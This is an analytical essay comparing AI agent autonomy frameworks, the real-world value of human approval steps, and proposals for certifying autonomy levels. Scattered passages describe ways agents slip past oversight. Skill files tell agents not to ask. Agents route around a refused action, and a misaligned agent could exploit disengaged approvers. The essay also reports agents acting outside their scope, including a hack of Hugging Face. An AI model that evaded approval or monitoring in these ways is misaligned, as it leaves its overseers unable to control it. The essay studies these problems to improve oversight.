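| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | A.3 | A.4 or A.5 (A.1 on a literal count of tasks) | Email agent, on most readings |
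| Feng and colleagues | L4 at most | L5 | Email agent |

The coding agent fits Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale because it leads the work while a person gives feedback. It also fits their definition of Level 2 because it has a substantive role "only when invoked". Nobody guides the email agent, so its permissions put it at Level 5. If Level 5 also requires good judgement about when to consult people, this agent may not fit any level.

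Mitchell and colleagues' table puts the coding agent at the top because it creates and runs new code. The email agent counts as a multi-step agent if the model decides when to stop, and as a tool call if a program runs it once per message. Under the definition in their text, both agents are semi-autonomous if the sandbox counts as a constraint, so neither ranks above the other.

The coding agent fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 well, since merging is the critical determination. The email agent is harder to place. It does its whole job alone, which suggests A.5, but its user can switch it off and whoever is watching the log could step in when something goes wrong, which suggests A.4. A.1 is unlikely, even though answering email is literally a single automated task, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, which also does one job, at A.3.

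The order is clearer on Feng and colleagues' scale. The coding agent asks for approval before a consequential action, so it is at L4, or lower if the user can also edit its plan or take over. The email agent is at L5 because its user can only watch and switch it off.

Mitchell and colleagues' table and Feng and colleagues' levels therefore put the two agents in opposite orders, however the ambiguities in either are resolved. The same reversal appears within Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles. The email agent has more autonomy than the coding agent, but it plausibly rates lower on efficacy (E.2 against E.3), goal complexity (GC.2 against GC.3) and generality (G.1 against G.2).

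No conversion table between the two scales can therefore be reliable, because any table that maps a higher level on Feng and colleagues' scale to an equal or higher level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale will misplace at least one of these agents. The 2026 frameworks wouldn't give a single ranking either. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* uses two axes. The email agent ranks higher on autonomy, but which agent ranks higher on agency depends on whether a reply to a customer counts as easy to undo. Under ExxonMobil's rules, an email agent that can't take back its replies and has no other safeguards belongs at A4, which the company could allow only for a C4 system. An agent that does little more than look up orders would probably be at C3, so it would need an approval step or some other mitigation.

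As with the calculator agent, the reversal doesn't prove that either scale is wrong, because a disagreement counts against a boundary only if both scales claim to measure the same property. According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework measures the agent's task performance, Morris and colleagues' measures the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' measures the user's role. The fourth framework, by Mitchell and colleagues, measures how much of the program the model controls. A developer who wants to know what code might run needs Mitchell and colleagues' scale, while a customer who wants to know whether a person reviewed a reply needs Feng and colleagues'.

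For the same reason, agreement between scales counts most when they measure the same thing. Lassiter and Bent also reproduce a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. At its four levels, a system may only recommend, act if a human approves, act unless a human stops it, or act with no human involvement. At the moment of merging, the coding agent is at the second level and the email agent is at the third. This ranking agrees with Feng and colleagues, Morris and colleagues and most readings of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The agreement gives the approval boundary only modest support, because Feng and colleagues say they borrow from Morris and colleagues' human-centred view. The coding agent also doesn't wait for approval while it works in its sandbox, so the OECD's scale ranks the two agents differently only for merging, the action that matters most.

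None of these rankings shows which agent is more dangerous, because the severity of a mistake can matter more than whether someone approves the action first, as it did with the payments and drafting agents. If the coding agent's user approves a change that breaks the company's payment system, the damage could be worse than a week of wrong replies, though a misaligned button probably wouldn't be.

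## Whether the approval boundary holds in use

Whether an agent has to ask before it acts is easy to check from its design, and a user who sees a bad request can refuse it. But the user may click "approve" every time or switch the requests off, and the agent then behaves much like one that never asks.

### What one click is worth

Feng and colleagues conclude that the L4 and L5 agents in their revenue example pose similar risks, because the only difference between them is one click on "approve".

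This is right when the danger comes from the user. Someone who wants an agent to run a fraudulent online shop will approve the shop, so the approval step protects nobody. A company that wants to know whether its model could help such a person should click approve itself and see what the agent does next.

Requiring approval can reduce the risk from an agent's own mistakes if the user reads the requests. Suppose an agent plans to sell a medicine that its user has no licence to sell. The user of an L4 agent can refuse, but an L5 agent would make the sale and break the law. The difference in risk between the two agents depends on how often users refuse when they should, which is u in the formula for expected harm.

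A misaligned agent is a harder case. Feng and colleagues leave open how to detect an agent that exploits a disengaged user to win approval for increasingly risky actions. The user would have to notice the pattern from requests that the agent writes.

### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has detailed figures on how people use approval. The researchers could follow whole sessions of Claude Code. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, they could see only individual tool calls, and they took a random sample of 998,481. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the underlying data instead of reading it themselves.

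| What Claude Code's users did | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude take every action in a session without approval | About 20% of sessions (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% of sessions (by 750 sessions) |
| Interrupted Claude while it was working | 5% of turns (users with around 10 sessions) | Around 9% of turns |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause.

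Experienced users approve nothing in advance in more than 40% of their sessions. They may have stopped overseeing the agent as they got used to it, but Anthropic favors the interpretation that they switch from approving actions to monitoring them. On that view, a new user checks each action beforehand and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong.

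The interruption figures only partly support Anthropic's reading. The rate nearly doubles with experience, but users still let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also reports the rates of interrupting and of switching approval off by experience, which doesn't show whether the same people do both.

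Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if they have the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude or add context in about 3 turns out of 100 (32% of 9%). The data don't include how many errors the other 97 turns contained, so we can't tell from them whether monitoring catches as much as approval did.

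Anthropic offers further explanations for the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code's default settings at the time also required approval for each action, so some of the shift may only be people changing a default they disliked. Now that most sessions start in auto mode, a new user begins closer to where an experienced user ended up in the February data.

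Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Approval and interruption rates don't measure this form of oversight. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice of approaches, which is closer to consulting the user than asking permission.

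Whether monitoring can replace approval depends on whether the user can undo the agent's work. A user who interrupts a coding agent after twenty minutes may lose only that time, but interrupting an agent that has been emailing customers doesn't recall the messages it has already sent.

### How many actions are risky

Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents looks reassuring. About 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

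Human involvement is probably lower than these figures, which Anthropic treats as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person in the process where there was none. But some companies may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and they think many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

People had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may give agents more of the complex work.

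Irreversible actions can cause most of the expected harm even when they are a small share of all actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, 8 of which nobody can undo, and is equally likely to get any of them wrong. If an irreversible error does 200 times as much damage as an ordinary one, those 8 actions account for about 62% of the expected harm (1,600 of 2,592 units). Anthropic's count of actions can't show this because it weights every action equally.

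### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic advises policymakers not to require users to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the product it studied, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The advice may be right, but outsiders can't check the data behind it. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It is mainly about how well people without coding experience can direct the agent, and it has the same limitation, since the company is again studying its own users.

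Independent research mostly supports the worry about approval but doesn't test Anthropic's claim about monitoring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what they needed to know. The two groups must overlap, since they total 111. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often approval works.

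*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. So a user in Anthropic's data who switches approval off after 750 sessions may have learned that the agent is reliable, or may be tired of the prompts.

People can also be wrong about how well they are checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. So asking users whether they review requests carefully won't show whether they do.

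### Instructions that change how often an agent asks

An agent may ask for approval less often even though its user has changed no settings. Many agents load *skills*, files of reusable instructions for particular kinds of task. People share and copy these files widely, and some contain instructions about when to involve a person.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. They split each skill into short units, such as sentences and lines of code, and used a list of phrases to find units that might concern oversight. Sanko labelled 2,097 units by hand as loosening human control, tightening it or doing neither. As a check, a language model independently labelled 1,000 of these, and in the last round the two agreed well (0.82, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then trained a program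 on the labelled units and applied it to the rest.

About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one instruction that loosened oversight, and 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. Of the loosening instructions, 70% applied everywhere, not just in a limited setting such as automated testing. Most seem meant for convenience, and Sanko and Tian found no sign of intent to harm. But an instruction that suits its author's test project also applies when someone else loads the skill in a live system.

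These figures are probably too low. The list of phrases found only an estimated 32% of the loosening instructions and 16% of the tightening ones, and the program missed more. The study measured only what the files contain, not what agents did after loading them.

The approval boundary is more reliable when software enforces the approval step than when the agent asks only because its instructions tell it to. A skill file can directly remove a step that exists only in the instructions. It can sometimes steer an agent around a software-enforced step too, but a developer can prevent this by keeping the enforcement out of the agent's reach. Two agents with the same approval policy may therefore operate at different autonomy levels, depending on which files they have loaded.

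### Measuring whether anyone reviews

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose letting the approver's behaviour decide an agent's level, to deal with the gap between the stated and the actual level. Their working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, has five tiers, from T0 to T4, for agents in banks and similar companies. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

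An agent qualifies for T2 only if the approval logs show that people actually review its proposals. The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve requests by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings require. Hsu and colleagues call the line between T2 and T3 behavioural and cite research on drivers who respond slowly after supervising a capable system.

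Each measure can mislead when used alone. A long delay may only mean the reviewer was away. The edit rate depends on the interface, because some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the user change the details first, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A low rejection rate may mean the agent rarely makes errors. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its requests, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. A perfect reviewer would approve that entire batch, as would someone who never reads the requests.

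Hsu and colleagues therefore add a test in which the company occasionally inserts a wrong proposal and blocks it before it can take effect. This test is much more informative. With 20 planted errors, the careful approver from the earlier example, who catches 80%, would stop about 16, and the careless one, who catches 10%, would stop about 2. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches errors.

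The proposal has two weaknesses. It lists indicators but does not set how many seconds or rejections would count as real review, so a company or regulator would have to choose a conventional cut-off. It also reclassifies a badly supervised T2 agent as T3, where safety still depends on a person responding when the agent asks, and someone who approves requests without reading them is poorly suited to that role. Hsu and colleagues recognise the general problem, saying that a well-designed T4 agent, which brings itself to a tested safe state, may be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable human fallback.

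### When the boundary is real

The approval boundary passes the jump test only when approval would stop a large share of the harm, and the evidence suggests that this depends on several conditions.

Approvers need few enough requests that they have time to read each one. Someone with ten minutes a day has two minutes for each of 5 requests but only three seconds for each of 200. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time, so the extra requests may also weaken review of the important ones. A developer can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask for approval of a whole plan, but the approver then has to judge steps the agent hasn't worked out yet.

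The approval boundary also holds only if waiting for approval does little harm. An agent can usually hold a draft contract overnight without much harm, but a bank's fraud system has to accept or decline a card payment within milliseconds, so no person could approve each decision. Requiring a signature afterwards would add a record of human involvement without giving anyone the chance to refuse.

The approver also has to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run a setup script that seems routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A clear description of the effects helps only if the approver knows enough to judge them, which is doubtful if they delegated the work because they can't do it.

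Finally, a refusal has to prevent the result the user was worried about, not just the action they refused. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to complete the task after a user denies permission. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent might instead move the files somewhere the user won't find them.

When these conditions hold, removing the approver could multiply the harm several times, as in the earlier example with the careful approver. Otherwise the boundary is only formal, and an L4 agent is close to an L5 agent, except that the user still has to click to approve. Both can happen with the same agent on the same day, for example if its user reads the first five requests carefully and approves the next hundred without looking.

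### Attaching the decision to the action

Alternatively, a company could decide when a person must intervene based on each action's risk, how easily someone can undo it and how sensitive the data is. A person might approve a payment in advance, watch a long data transfer while it runs, and review a batch of internal notes at the end of the day. Another AI system could check routine actions and pass doubtful ones to a person. The company could relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable.

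Setting approval requirements by action fits the evidence on attention better than assigning a single level to the whole agent. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that asks only about those would make 4 requests in a task of 500 actions, few enough for a person to read. This approach also accounts for severity, which a single level leaves out. Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. They add that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

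But somebody still has to classify the actions, and the students in Pochampally's study often disagreed about when an agent should ask. Relaxing approval after good performance is also risky, because a reliable record on small refunds is weak evidence that an agent will handle large ones well.

Rules about individual actions also miss problems that arise from the task as a whole. Participants in the *Let the Agent Do It?* study found that agents stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. An agent might have permission to read a salary file and to post in a company chat. Each action could be harmless by itself. If the agent posts a summary of the salaries, an approver who judges one action at a time might miss the connection. Someone reviewing the whole day's work might notice it, but only after colleagues had read the message.

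## Whether an autonomy level can be certified

A company that connects somebody else's agent to its systems usually can't see how the agent treats its users, so it has to trust the developer's description. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party check that description and issue an autonomy certificate. The certificate, a digital document, would give the highest autonomy level at which the agent may operate with one set of technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) in one operating environment. It would stay with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could look it up.

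### How a developer would get a certificate

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer gives the issuer private access to a working version of the agent.
2. The developer also submits an *autonomy case*, which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
3. The issuer runs its own private tests to see whether the agent meets the objectives in the autonomy case.
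4. If it does, the issuer grants a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the developer can revise the agent, the case or both.
5. If the specifications or the environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate by going through the procedure again, perhaps faster when the change is minor.

The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a company. Feng and colleagues' closest analogy is Cloudflare, an internet company that issues certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. A web certificate helps a browser connect securely to a shop, but it doesn't show that the shop will send the goods. Likewise, an L3 certificate would show that an agent consults its user, not that it does good work. It would also be harder to issue, because a program can check a website's configuration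 in seconds, but a person has to judge an agent's behaviour.

The autonomy case is modelled on the *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given context. Both contain objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. A developer could prepare the two together and use one to support the other. For example, an L3 autonomy case might support the claim that an agent is safe in high-stakes work because it asks for advice before acting.

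Neither an autonomy case nor a safety case implies the other. An L5 agent inside a sealed simulation may be safe. An L4 agent that can move a company's money may have a sound autonomy case and still be dangerous if its user approves every request without reading it.

The developer also writes the objectives that the issuer tests, so it could submit an L4 case that covers payments and emails but omits file deletion. The issuer would need its own minimum objectives for each level to prevent this.

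It is hard to show by testing that an agent behaves at a level "and no higher". Suppose the issuer gives an agent 300 chances to act without the required approval, and it asks every time. The issuer can be 95% confident only that the agent skips approval less than about 1% of the time (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure). At a rate of 1%, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a week would make about 10 without approval. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use.

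### When a certificate stops being valid

Feng and colleagues give two examples of changes after which a certificate should be renewed. Giving an agent a new tool that can alter a database creates more situations in which it may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new tasks that the user and agent can divide between them.

Developers make and know about these changes, but users can change an agent too. The certified specifications include prompts, and a user who loads a skill file adds instructions that Sanko and Tian found may loosen oversight. Users of Dots, Muse and Claude Code can also choose which actions need approval. An issuer could certify such products at their most permissive settings, which would put many of them at or near L5. Or it could certify one locked configuration, but outsiders would then learn little about an agent whose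 user has unlocked it.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a way to catch changes that nobody reports. It defines five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent gets a level for one class of task when its test results meet that level's requirements. The agent drops to a lower level automatically if repeated tests or data from live use show that a measure has passed its limit, as might happen after a model upgrade. This is quicker than waiting for a developer to apply for renewal, but the agent keeps its level until a measure passes its limit, and changes that no measure covers would go unnoticed.

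### Finding the level by adding help

A developer needs to know which level to claim before writing an autonomy case. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on benchmarks that score only task completion, but these benchmarks don't show what the agent's user had to do.

Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a standby user helps the agent and keeps a log of the help. The user can be a person or another AI. The tester chooses a threshold T for the accuracy or completion rate that counts as success, then proceeds as follows:

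1. Run the agent on the benchmark with no user involvement. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
2. If it doesn't, run it again with a user who approves and rejects actions. If it now reaches T, it is at L4.
3. If it still falls short, add consultation, in which the user gives feedback and preferences. If it reaches T, it is at L3.
4. Continue with collaboration (L2) and then with a user who directs the work (L1) until the agent reaches T.
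5. Read the logs to confirm that the help matches the level's description.

Suppose an agent does one kind of task and gets the following invented scores.

| User involvement | Score | T = 60% | T = 70% | T = 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | Passes: L5 | Fails | Fails |
| Approvals | 74% | Not needed | Passes: L4 | Fails |
| Approvals and consultation | 88% | Not needed | Not needed | Passes: L3 |

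The agent moves from L5 to L4 to L3 as T rises, although the agent itself hasn't changed. Feng and colleagues don't recommend a value for T, so two issuers who chose 70% and 75% would give this agent different levels. The choice of T is conventional, so the levels that depend on it are partly conventional.

Chance also affects the result. If the agent's true success rate without help is 62%, there is roughly a 30% chance that it scores below 60% on a 100-task benchmark and so misses L5 at the lowest threshold.

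The agent must also reach T on all the main tasks. An agent that schedules meetings correctly 95% of the time but writes acceptable reports only 40% of the time would miss L5, even though a company could reasonably let it schedule meetings alone. *Soei* avoids this problem by granting a separate level for each class of task.

The procedure can be expensive, since it takes five rounds to find that an agent is at L1. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to be, then reducing the help after a success or increasing it after a failure. This gives the same answer as starting from L5 only if extra help never lowers the score, and they think that users sometimes make the result worse. Suppose T is 70% and an agent scores 72% alone (L5), 66% with approvals (L4) and 75% with consultation (L3). A tester who starts at L5 sees the agent pass and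 stops there. A tester who starts at L3 sees the agent pass, then fail at L4, and settles on L3.

### The help an agent needs and the help it asks for

Feng and colleagues write that autonomy evaluations should measure the user involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure looks for the minimum involvement "needed". The involvement an agent requests depends mostly on its design, while the involvement it needs depends on its capability. The certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent acts alone, which is also a design choice, so the procedure measures the wrong property for that purpose.

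A very capable agent can test as L4 or L5 even if its developer built it to ask before every step, as an L1 agent might. If the tester switches off the requests to see how the agent does alone, it reaches T and tests as L5. If the tester leaves them on, the agent stalls in the first round because nobody answers, then passes the second round, when somebody clicks "approve", and tests as L4.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a weak agent accepts help but never waits for it. Alone, it does 20% of its tasks correctly, and it reaches T only when a user works alongside it, so it tests as L2, which corresponds to low risk in Liu and colleagues' classification. The agent gets this low-risk level because it performs poorly alone, yet in use it may well run with nobody watching and fail four times out of five.

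The classification also gives developers a reason to exploit this error. An L5 agent is automatically in the highest risk tier, so a developer whose agent barely reached T on its own could escape that tier by making the agent slightly worse.

One could defend the procedure by treating the certificate as a licence. Feng and colleagues describe it as giving the maximum level at which an agent is *permitted* to operate, and it makes sense to require consultation for an agent that does poorly without it. *Separating Capability from Permission* also uses capability as a ceiling, and compares this to an employer requiring sign-off from someone who could do the task alone. On this reading, an L5 result for the agent that always asks means only that it is competent enough for L5.

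But the claim in the autonomy case is that the agent won't go above its level, and a licence can't establish that. A driving licence doesn't stop anyone from speeding. A useful certificate would therefore need to state both the highest level the agent is competent for and the level the deployed version can't exceed. An issuer could use assisted evaluation for the first, but *Separating Capability from Permission* cautions that levels tied to particular benchmarks may become obsolete as techniques change.

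A competence test would also work better with a stricter threshold for higher levels. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for certifying company agents before release, requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. It presents this as a design rule, not a result. If the pass marks were 90% for L5 and 70% for L4, the agent in the table would be competent for L4, and its developer could get it certified for L5 only by improving it.

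### Testing whether the agent asks

To fill in the second entry, an issuer has to find out when the agent stops for its user. Many of the checks are simple, and none requires scoring the quality of the work.

| Boundary | What a tester can do | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | Give the agent a task, answer none of its requests, and see whether it acts | How much work one request may set off |
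| L2 to L3 | Try to edit its work and take over | Whether an agent with a takeover button can still be L3 |
| L3 to L4 | Ignore its plan and see whether it starts work | How many open questions an L4 agent may ask |
| L4 to L5 | Set a task that includes a consequential action, then refuse it | Which actions are consequential |

An outsider can therefore observe part of every boundary. The last boundary becomes almost fully observable once somebody writes down which actions need approval. The agent should carry out the tasks with working tools, because the models that Pochampally tested asked for approval less often when they acted than when they only judged a proposed action. The tester should also keep watching after refusing approval, since an agent may look for another way to get the same result.

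Such a test produces two error rates. Suppose an agent faces 100 situations that require approval and 100 that don't, and it asks for approval in 97 of the first group and 30 of the second. Only the 3 missed requests violate a limit on autonomy, so an agent that asked all 200 times would pass the test perfectly. The 30 needless requests still matter, because a user who has to answer too many may stop reading them.

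*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use people's online accounts for them, argues for a similar approach. Certification should assess whether the agent completes the task within its authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record. It should also be specific to the task, so that permission to compare products doesn't extend to paying for one. The standard should be stricter for taking actions than for handling information, and strictest for actions that are irreversible or costly.

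The length of the test tasks also affects the result. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* counts a run as compliant only if every step stays within the agent's permissions and rules. If an agent complies in 99.9% of its steps and its errors are independent, about 95% of its 50-step runs will be compliant, but only about 61% of its 500-step runs. A certificate based on short tasks would overstate how reliably the agent complies on long ones.

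### Enforcing the level in software

Instead of estimating how often an agent asks for human input, developers can decide in advance when it asks. AutoGen, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, has a `human_input_mode` setting with three values. An agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until it receives a command to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for human input.

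Even a setting this simple needs checking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent set to "always" waits for its user unless the developer has given it an automatic reply, in which case it may continue after a delay. Two agents with the same setting can therefore behave very differently when the user is away.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines levels that software around the agent could enforce. An A1 agent can propose consequential actions but can't carry them out. An A2 agent can carry them out only after human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", so another program might be able to confirm them with no person involved. An A3 agent acts alone within set limits, and an A4 agent can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Feng and colleagues' levels don't distinguish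 agents that can delegate from those that can't. A certificate issuer would need that distinction, because an L4 agent that can start an L5 helper isn't really limited to L4.

Enforcement makes the issuer's job much easier, because the issuer doesn't need 30,000 trials to confirm that a payment program rejects requests without approval. The issuer still has to check that the agent can't change or bypass the program, and repeat that check when the model changes.

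Enforced approval still depends on the approver, as the evidence on rubber-stamping shows. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing an agent together with a policy for human review. In its main example, a clinical audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states how confident it is. The policy determines which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. The researchers choose the cheapest policy that reaches a target reliability, then test it unchanged on cases they held back.

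The study compared 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Two of them, one using GPT-5.4 and the other Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the GPT-5.4 system needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while the Sonnet 5 system needed them to review only 29.6%. This is probably because the Sonnet 5 system's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors.

With T at 70%, an assisted evaluation would put both systems at L5 and miss this difference. A certificate that a system is 76% reliable if clinicians review about 30% of its cases would be more useful to a hospital than a level. But the method uses a model of the human reviewers, so the result holds only if real clinicians review as well as the modeled ones.

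### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent's autonomy without running it. They inspect its orchestration code, the software that connects the model to its tools and its user, and grade five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern the agent's impact and three its oversight.

In a pilot, three researchers graded ten applications built on AutoGen by looking for particular settings. For example, an application whose `human_input_mode` was "never" got the highest grade for that attribute. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

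| Attribute | What the highest grade means | Applications with that grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run code, so almost any action is possible | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No set limit on exchanges between agents | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

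The researchers agreed fairly well on whether a person is involved, the attribute closest to Feng and colleagues' levels. They agreed least on what the agent can do, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

Human involvement is also difficult to grade. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in the same terms, with one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do the work without one. Yet Dream Team has the highest autonomy grade for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. The difference seems to depend on which sub-agent the grader treats as representative. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

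Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an easy preliminary check but object that it misses how the user and agent interact. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether the agent asks good questions or asks at the right time. For the narrower question of whether an agent could make a payment without approval, the code may be better evidence than any number of test runs, because it can reveal a route the agent did not take in those runs.

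An issuer can't rely on the framework's reputation, however. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default of running code in a container and ran it directly on the host machine. The issuer would therefore need to see each developer's code, which a company might share in confidence but probably wouldn't publish.

### A developer rating its own work

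Many developers will rate their own agents because this is cheaper than hiring an outsider. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the assessor selects the most appropriate of Feng and colleagues' levels. The framework calls for reassessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or context change, but includes no test of the selected level.

Anthropic published a much more elaborate self-rating in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, the AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

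According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5. To measure this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

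This procedure rates what happened in practice, which neither code inspection nor assisted evaluation does. It also shows that an autonomy level isn't a fixed property of a model, since Claude led about a quarter of the work and collaborated on most of the rest, depending on the task and how people chose to use it. This supports Feng and colleagues' decision to tie each certificate to an environment and a set of specifications.

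The index is weak evidence for a certificate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrated its own contribution would inflate the figure, and outsiders can't recheck the ratings without the records.

The records may also contain little evidence of supervision, which separates AL4 from AL5. A Slack message can show that an employee assigned a task and received the result, but not how carefully she checked it. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is automatic. Mint reports that an online monitor checks every action agents take on the company's most-used internal platform and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach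 a person. Employees presumably also look at the work they assign, but the monitoring figures don't show how often.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify measurements like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would address the conflict of interest, but the index would still describe past work, whereas a certificate is supposed to limit what an agent does next.

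### Whether anyone has issued a certificate

Autonomy certificates seem to exist only as proposals. There is no well-known case of a body issuing or piloting one, and the 2026 research on certifying agents consists largely of proposed schemes. A company or agency could have run a trial without publishing it.

METR, one of the issuers that Feng and colleagues suggest, carries out assessments inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It illustrates a problem that an issuer would face, although it isn't a certificate and doesn't assign an autonomy level. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers advance faster. METR had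 the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Like METR's readers, the buyer of a certified agent would often have to rely on the issuer's judgement without seeing the evidence.

The issuer would also need a way to withdraw a certificate quickly. Some agents acted outside their authorised scope during tests in 2026, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a hack that Campbell (2026) mentions in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A certificate covers one environment, so it would no longer apply to an agent that had broken out of that environment. But other companies' software would still find the certificate in the agent's metadata and might let the agent in.

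*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes digitally signed certificates that act as an agent's professional licence, with continuous checks against data from its live work. It acknowledges that the scheme still lacks a formal protocol for issuing certificates, retesting agents whose behaviour changes, and revoking certificates after a safety incident. It also doesn't settle what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended. Stopping at once isn't always safe, as with the half-moved customer records.
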